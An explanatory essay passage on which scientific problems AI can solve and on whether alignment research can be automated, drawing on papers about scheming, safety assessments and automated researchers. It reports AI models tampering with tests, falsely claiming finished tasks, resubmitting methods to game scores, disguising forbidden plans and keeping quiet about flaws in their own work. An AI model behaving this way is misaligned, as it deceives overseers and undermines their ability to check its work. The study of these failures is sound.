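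The first two conditions aren't strictly necessary either. Nine mathematicians had to check the unit distance proof, which was slow and laborious, but they only had one proof to read. GPT-5.6 Pro solved two of Gowers's problems at the first attempt. A laborious check is practical if p is high enough that few attempts need checking. AlphaGo Zero did without the third condition by generating its own examples of good play. The fourth condition is harder to do without.

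### When thinking can replace new measurements

An AI that reasons well may need far fewer experiments in a subject that has the simple underlying structure Cunningham describes, so waiting for experiments may slow it less than people often suggest.

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how fast a bacterium grows in every mixture of 20 nutrients, where each nutrient is either present or absent. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 mixtures. If each nutrient changes the growth rate by a fixed amount whatever else is in the mixture, the laboratory can calculate every rate from 21 accurate measurements: one with no nutrients and one with each nutrient alone. If nutrients also affect each other in pairs, it needs another 190 measurements, one for each pair, or 211 in total. If the growth rate in one mixture can't be calculated from the rates in others, it has to test all 1,048,576.

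Finding a simple structure can therefore replace a million measurements, and a model that thinks longer could help find it. It might work out from published biochemistry which nutrients are likely to interact. But somebody still has to make the 21 measurements, and a few more to check that the structure is right. Cunningham argues that many subjects that looked complicated have turned out to have a simple structure. AlphaFold's success in predicting protein shapes supports this, although it learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

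Thinking can't settle a question when rival explanations fit the existing data equally well. Suppose patients with some disease have high levels of a protein. Either the protein causes the disease (A) or the disease raises the protein (B). Bayes' rule gives the odds of A against B after seeing the data:

new odds = old odds × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

Both explanations predict high levels, so the final fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Another thousand papers reporting high levels won't help decide between them, but a trial of a drug that lowers the protein could. If patients would improve 80 per cent of the time under A and 20 per cent under B, an improvement multiplies the odds of A over B by four.

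A model may still be able to make the trial unnecessary. If thousands of people already take the drug for something else, their medical records could contain an answer that nobody has looked for, though people who take a drug often differ in other ways from those who don't, which can skew the comparison. It is often hard to tell in advance whether a problem needs new data or a better search of existing data.

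Even when no data are missing, AI can face another obstacle, called computational irreducibility. Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?* uses the term for systems whose behaviour nobody can predict faster than by running them step by step. One example is rule 30, which produces each row of black and white cells from the one before. A cell becomes black if exactly one of these conditions holds: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black. The rule is short, but the pattern it produces is so complicated that there is no known general shortcut for computing a distant row.

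The essay concludes that AI will never be able to solve all of science. That may well be right, but the same limit applies to people. The essay also acknowledges that such systems always have some features that can be predicted with less work. In its main experiment, a network with about 800,000 weights, trained on 32 million examples from a system of this kind, predicted the simple parts of the pattern but got the details of the complicated parts wrong. The network had to predict the pattern without running the rule, whereas a language model can write a program that runs it.

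### A disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a biological discovery that started with existing data and soon needed new experiments. Its biologists had told Claude agents to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins for new systems of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input and submitted 19 reports.

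One AI agent was reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. It wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye", then counted the repeats and searched the literature for similar systems. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that an ordinary search program would have missed the pattern, because such programs look only for features specified in advance.

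According to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*, a 2021 paper had already described a reverse transcriptase of this type in a virus called MarsHill, and the DNA next to it. Claude's contribution was to recognise the repeats and connect them with the enzyme and a neighbouring gene.

Nobody knows what the system does. Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, but they haven't shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those RNAs. A model could propose many functions from the DNA sequence, but scientists would have to test them in a laboratory to find out which is right.

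Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the discovery was Claude's own. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that he says Anthropic's finding matches that work. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement, using the same experimental data that Claude later found. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper about the enzymes, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on them.

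Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists can't see those conversations. Outsiders can't check the last two claims. The record of the agent noticing the repeats is some evidence that it found them itself. But training on Mestre's drafts could have made it more likely to notice them without leaving a trace in that record.

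Independent discovery is plausible, because two groups that analyse the same data may well find the same thing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Anthropic could test whether Claude's discovery was independent by repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre uploaded his drafts. If that model also found the system, it would be strong evidence against copying, but a failure would prove little because an older model is also less capable.

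If Mestre's account of his own work is right, people found the system before Claude did but had not published it. If Claude found it independently, the result would still be good evidence of what AI can do with existing data, since the search took less than a day.

### Experiments that AI proposes

The agents decided which leads to follow, and human scientists did all the laboratory work on the result. AI systems had proposed experiments before. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier systems that proposed drug candidates, protein designs and hypotheses about biological mechanisms, which laboratories then confirmed.

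In this arrangement AI can get around the fourth condition because a laboratory collects the missing data, but the computing and laboratory work still cost money. Anthropic has also had Claude design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target and can block or activate it. Claude could spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target. The faster biology models should reduce that bill, but they don't make it cheaper to produce a protein and measure whether it binds. A competition Anthropic announced with Adaptyv Bio includes laboratory tests of more than 5,000 designs, a tiny fraction of what a computer can generate.

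A system that chooses experiments therefore has to choose ones for which rival explanations predict different results. In the example of the protein and the disease, measuring the protein in more patients would be easy but would leave the question open.

### Three problems compared

The first example, from combinatorics, is to find how many whole numbers from 1 to N you can choose so that no two pairs have the same difference. For N = 7 you can choose 1, 2, 5 and 7, whose differences are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The size of any such set is a lower bound on the answer, and a program can check a set of 100 numbers by comparing 4,950 differences. Each attempt takes little computation, the definitions contain everything the solver needs, and no experiment could add to them. All four conditions hold, so AI should be able to raise the best known lower bound if a larger set exists.

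An upper bound is harder to establish because it requires a proof that no larger set exists. A proof checker can verify a finished proof but gives little guidance in finding one. Attempts still take fewer resources than laboratory work, but existing mathematics may or may not contain the right methods.

Speeding up a computing routine also meets all four conditions. The developer runs the old and new versions on the same inputs, compares the outputs and measures the time. The main weakness of this check is that a routine may pass every test and still fail on an untested input. If people have already spent years improving the routine, the remaining gains are likely to be closer to Gurobi's recent ones than to the fourfold gain claimed for the biology models.

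Most cases of motor neurone disease have no known cause. The best way to test a proposed cause is often a trial in which doctors try to block it, but trials take years, and patients can't be asked to test thousands of ideas. Some of the evidence may already be scattered through the literature, as it was for the link between magnesium and migraine. But patients see doctors after the damage has begun, and the decisive evidence may require blood samples from years earlier that nobody took.

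For a disease like this, generating more hypotheses helps very little, because each one is so expensive to test. Suppose a test costs $1 million and one hypothesis in 50 is right. Finding a right one costs $50 million on average, even if the hypotheses are free. If AI could select hypotheses well enough that one in ten was right, the average cost would fall to $10 million. To do that, it would have to judge which hypotheses are worth testing before anyone could check its judgement.

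## Problems whose solutions are hard to check: the case of AI alignment research

For many problems in AI alignment, nobody knows how to test whether a proposed solution works. A drug trial for motor neurone disease takes years, but it can eventually show whether the drug works.

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It concerns what a system tries to do, not how well it does it. An aligned coding assistant may write a program that fails its tests, but it won't tamper with the tests to hide the failure. Current models sometimes tamper with tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, cites developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a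 task in 29 per cent of samples.

People can often catch current models doing this. The unsolved problem is how to align systems more capable than people. Nobody has done it, so the human record contains no worked solution for a model to learn. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has conceded that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*

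Neither human researchers nor AI systems have a worked solution to the alignment problem. They can still make progress, since people have solved other problems without one, and AI systems have already done so in mathematics. The bigger difficulty with alignment is checking the answer. A developer wants to know how a system would behave if it had the power to do serious harm, but can't safely give it that power to find out.

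Developers still plan to hand much of this research to AI. They expect AI to speed up its own development, and human safety researchers may be too few and too slow to keep up. Leike thinks it would be much easier to build a trustworthy system that does alignment research as well as people do than to align a superhuman system directly. The first system would help align a slightly more capable successor, which would help align the next.

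### How careful research could still mislead

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could fail disastrously even if no AI system tries to deceive anyone. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Before releasing a more capable system, a developer needs an overall safety assessment. This estimates how likely the system is to be scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
2. The assessment depends on judgements that have no clear standard and that people get wrong in systematic ways.
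3. AI agents that learn research from human approval will make mistakes in these judgements, mostly of the kinds that human reviewers miss.
4. The mistakes will be correlated, so many studies can be wrong together.
5. Developers can't rely on trial and error to find the mistakes, because releasing a misaligned system could be catastrophic.
6. A developer could therefore become confident that a dangerous system is safe.

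Step 2 doesn't apply to every task without a clear standard. Anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is hard to define exactly what makes something look like one. Judging how much an honesty test on one model reveals about a more capable model is much harder. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves. Physicists gave it up after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. This example supports step 2, but it also shows that experiments can correct bad judgement, which is why the argument needs step 5.

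Step 3 describes a selection effect. Suppose an agent's early reports contain 90 errors that reviewers notice and 10 that they don't. Training on the reviewers' verdicts should remove most of the 90 and none of the 10, which may even become more common if they make the results look better. Human researchers also want approval, so agents differ from them in this respect only by degree. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

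For step 4, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system isn't scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how models behave. An example with invented numbers shows how much sharing a theory could matter. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the system is scheming before anyone tests it. Each paper reports one test, which a safe system always passes and a scheming system passes half the time. If the tests are independent, the probability that a scheming system passes all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. After ten passes, the probability that the system is scheming is about 0.1 per cent.

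Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system would pass every test. Its probability of passing all ten is then

0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 = 0.101

and the probability that the system is scheming is 0.101/1.101, or about 9 per cent. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would barely lower it. Using several different models to do the research might not help much, since different models often give similar answers.

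Step 5 is the easiest to dispute, because many alignment failures are not catastrophic and developers learn from them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test their methods on weaker models, whose misbehaviour is often easy to spot. They worry about the first systems capable of causing a catastrophe, because methods that worked on weaker models may not work on these systems.

### Research that experiments can check

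In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text. In most empirical science, people have to interpret the results, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments. In what he calls conceptual research, they can only think and argue about the question. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

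Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, thinks much alignment research is ordinary empirical science. He is fairly optimistic about automating it because people have a good record of evaluating such science. Even a very abstract idea can be part of empirical science if it makes predictions. Physicists could test relativity, for example, even though it changed their concepts of space and time.

He also thinks automated empirical research could make AI more trustworthy in conceptual research. Suppose people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. Researchers could train a model on level 1 and see whether it also does well on level 2, which would give some evidence about level 3. They could also have two AI systems debate a question before a human judge and see when the judge reaches the right answer. Automated researchers could run many experiments like these to find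 out which methods of supervision work.

Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can confirm the last step. Success at level 2 is good evidence about level 3 only if researchers understand how the ability generalises, and they can't measure that directly when they can't mark work at level 3. Carlsmith accepts that such experiments are harder in subjects like philosophy, where people don't agree on the answers, and that combining varied evidence into a risk assessment is partly conceptual work. But he is cautiously optimistic that the first trustworthy automated researcher won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Nobody can yet settle by experiment whether he is right.

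Carlsmith finds commercial incentives somewhat reassuring, because companies that want AI to do biology or plan business strategy also need to evaluate work that has no simple score, so they will spend money on the problem. However, a developer who gets bad advice from an AI system about a training run loses some time and money and tries again, whereas there may be no second attempt after a mistaken safety assessment.

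### Ten failures that researchers could measure

In the Anthropic project *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI does at alignment research when there is a score to improve. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and complying with harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. Public tests already existed for many such failures, and the researchers checked each test before using it.

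For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small open model, and spent about half an hour training it on one graphics chip. A separate program then scored the retrained model. The agents could see one another's results and build on them.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the training had achieved:

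(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.7 closed a quarter of the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share closed over three to five tests. If a method closes half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 33 per cent but the geometric mean is zero, so a method had to raise the model's score on every test. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions.

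For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model on a test the agents had not seen. The gains held when the researchers applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Some misbehaviour remained, and in two comparisons on sycophancy, the full set of agents closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. When agents had only one test to improve, the gains did not generalise, so the results depended on people having built several good tests of the same behaviour.

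The agents also relied on published methods. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals used an approach based on a 2023 paper. Without the literature survey, the share of the gap they closed fell from 29 to 21 per cent, although the researchers ran each version only once. The agents could not train on a stronger model's answers, and about three quarters of the methods used the small model's own outputs instead, so the training was more like reinforcement learning than imitation.

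Twenty-eight human safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates the agents' score. If 150 methods were equally good and the scores had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high.

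Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. But every agent had access to the same survey of human research, so human ideas may still have been necessary.

In another experiment, a weaker model helped to align a stronger one, as the plan for successive generations requires. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

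The researchers detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other agents copied a test's format in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. The true number may be higher, because Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code in advance and confirmed suspected cheating afterwards. Any blind spot it has may affect all three stages, the kind of correlated error that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

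In an earlier version of their paper, titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. They later dropped this wording and changed the title to limit the claim to well-characterized failures. These changes are sensible because fallible humans chose the benchmarks and still have to judge whether a better score means a safer model.

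### Whether cleverer models would be enough

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, makes a different objection to automated alignment. It argues that the main obstacles to alignment research are structural, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes the assumption that AI's limited ability is what holds the research back, so that the research will speed up as models become more capable and more dangerous. Some researchers and forecasters have concluded from this assumption that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

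Chen and colleagues' results partly support this. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers, but they could start only after people had defined the failures and validated the tests. Developers may also not be ready to decide when to trust such agents. Alignment researchers told the publication Transformer that they knew of no public benchmark that tests whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research on its own, and of no agreement on how aligned is enough.

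Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the paper's title, because agents made real progress in less than two days once the tests existed. More capable models might also help build the next set of tests, although those tests would need checking too.

### Two research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model, Opus 4.8, on two research questions that had no score to improve. Each came from a different paper that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but was not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it learned from. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented GPUs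 to produce a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

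Both agents abandoned good ideas too early. Each began with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and moved to a less interesting hypothesis when the test failed. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 36 to 48 hours but stopped after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it decided to argue that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the agent's paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

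Neither agent used even half of its $3,000. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the research.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. The model spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, but its work had many of the same problems, including experiments too small to support a conclusion. So these problems don't seem to be specific to one model or its software.

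The evaluation covered only two questions, and the graders were not neutral. They knew that AI had written the papers, had answered the same questions in their own way, and had co-written the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. But the team did not find everything it expected. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction thought the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen. The researchers have released the reviews so that others can judge them, and they plan to test newer models, which may do better.

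Both studies used Opus 4.8, so the difference in their results probably comes largely from the tasks. Chen and colleagues' agents could try about 150 methods for each failure, and they received a score after each attempt that they could learn from. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, an agent had to decide for itself whether a failed test pointed to a problem with the idea or with the test.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

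One reason to hope for automated research on such questions is that people can often recognise good work they couldn't have produced, just as they can check an integral they couldn't have found. If judging alignment research is also easier than doing it, people could supervise agents that are better researchers than they are, and the agents could train on those judgements.

Kirgis and colleagues found some support for this. The AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, although the agents hadn't avoided those faults when doing the research. But a reviewer that rejects every paper would also have been right about both of these papers. One reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. The AI reviewers also listed serious faults alongside minor ones, so the agents treated them all as equally important.

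A model may also judge work better when asked to. Transformer reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 described glaring problems in its work that the model hadn't mentioned but identified at once when asked. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that reinforcement learning "incentivizes not pointing out issues in your own work". If he is right, developers could get better reviews by having a separate model do them and rewarding it for finding faults.

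Carlsmith considers a related argument that if people could eventually solve alignment on their own, they could also recognise a solution, including one produced by an AI system. He replies that people judge work partly by who produced it. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent it, but a superintelligent suspect could invent one easily. Similarly, a supervisor who catches a colleague's honest mistakes may miss errors the colleague has hidden on purpose. Researchers also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, and hiring experts to write rubrics would not settle that disagreement.

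Splitting a question into smaller ones can make it easier to judge, but only up to a point. Carlsmith doubts that a large team with no training in physics could evaluate new work in string theory, even with AI systems debating the details for them. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgements, and that someone has to combine the answers while allowing for errors they may share.

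Finding a flaw in an argument may well be easier than writing the argument. Noticing what it leaves out is often harder, because a reviewer has to think of a danger to notice that a safety assessment omits it.

### Alignment, philosophy and long-range policy

Some alignment research closely resembles the problems AI already solves. Reducing a known failure in a small model at least roughly meets all four conditions for such problems: automatic tests check the results quickly, though imperfectly, each attempt takes half an hour, the useful methods are in the literature, and the experiment supplies any missing data. Proving a theorem about a method of supervision is ordinary mathematics, and a proof checker can verify the result, but it can't establish whether the theorem's assumptions describe a real AI system.

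Other parts of alignment research meet fewer of the conditions. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for several days, so each attempt would be slow and expensive. Other failures have no test because nobody has noticed them yet. Judging whether a method will work on a system more capable than any that exists requires some data that nobody can collect until someone builds the system. In an overall safety assessment, the main difficulty is deciding how much each result matters, and no verifier exists for that decision.

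Philosophy has the same division, although Carlsmith treats the subject as mainly conceptual. A proof checker can verify that three ethical principles contradict one another, but not which one to give up. A model might find a contradiction that philosophers have missed. Philosophy rarely needs new measurements, and arguments take a model little compute to generate, so it could produce a thousand for each answer, but readers would have no reliable way to pick out the sound ones. Carlsmith thinks frontier models were already decent at philosophy in 2025, better than most smart undergraduates. That judgement is about how well they argue, which people can assess without knowing whether the conclusions are true.

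Long-range policy also lacks the data. If a government adopts a plan for the next 50 years, its citizens have to wait to see the results, and they never see what a different plan would have done. They may also disagree about which results count as success. Parts of the plan are easier to check. A model can forecast next year's tax revenue and learn from its error, and a government can try a subsidy in some towns but not in others. Such tests would help with the near-term parts, but good forecasts for next year don't guarantee good forecasts for year 50. Long-range policy shares this problem with the level 3 physics questions, except that people eventually find out what happened in year 50.

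A wrong philosophical theory can survive for centuries without doing much damage, and a later government can usually repeal a bad policy. It is therefore safer to let AI systems try out ideas in philosophy and policy, even wrong ones, than to rely on them to assess the safety of a system that could prevent people from correcting the mistake.
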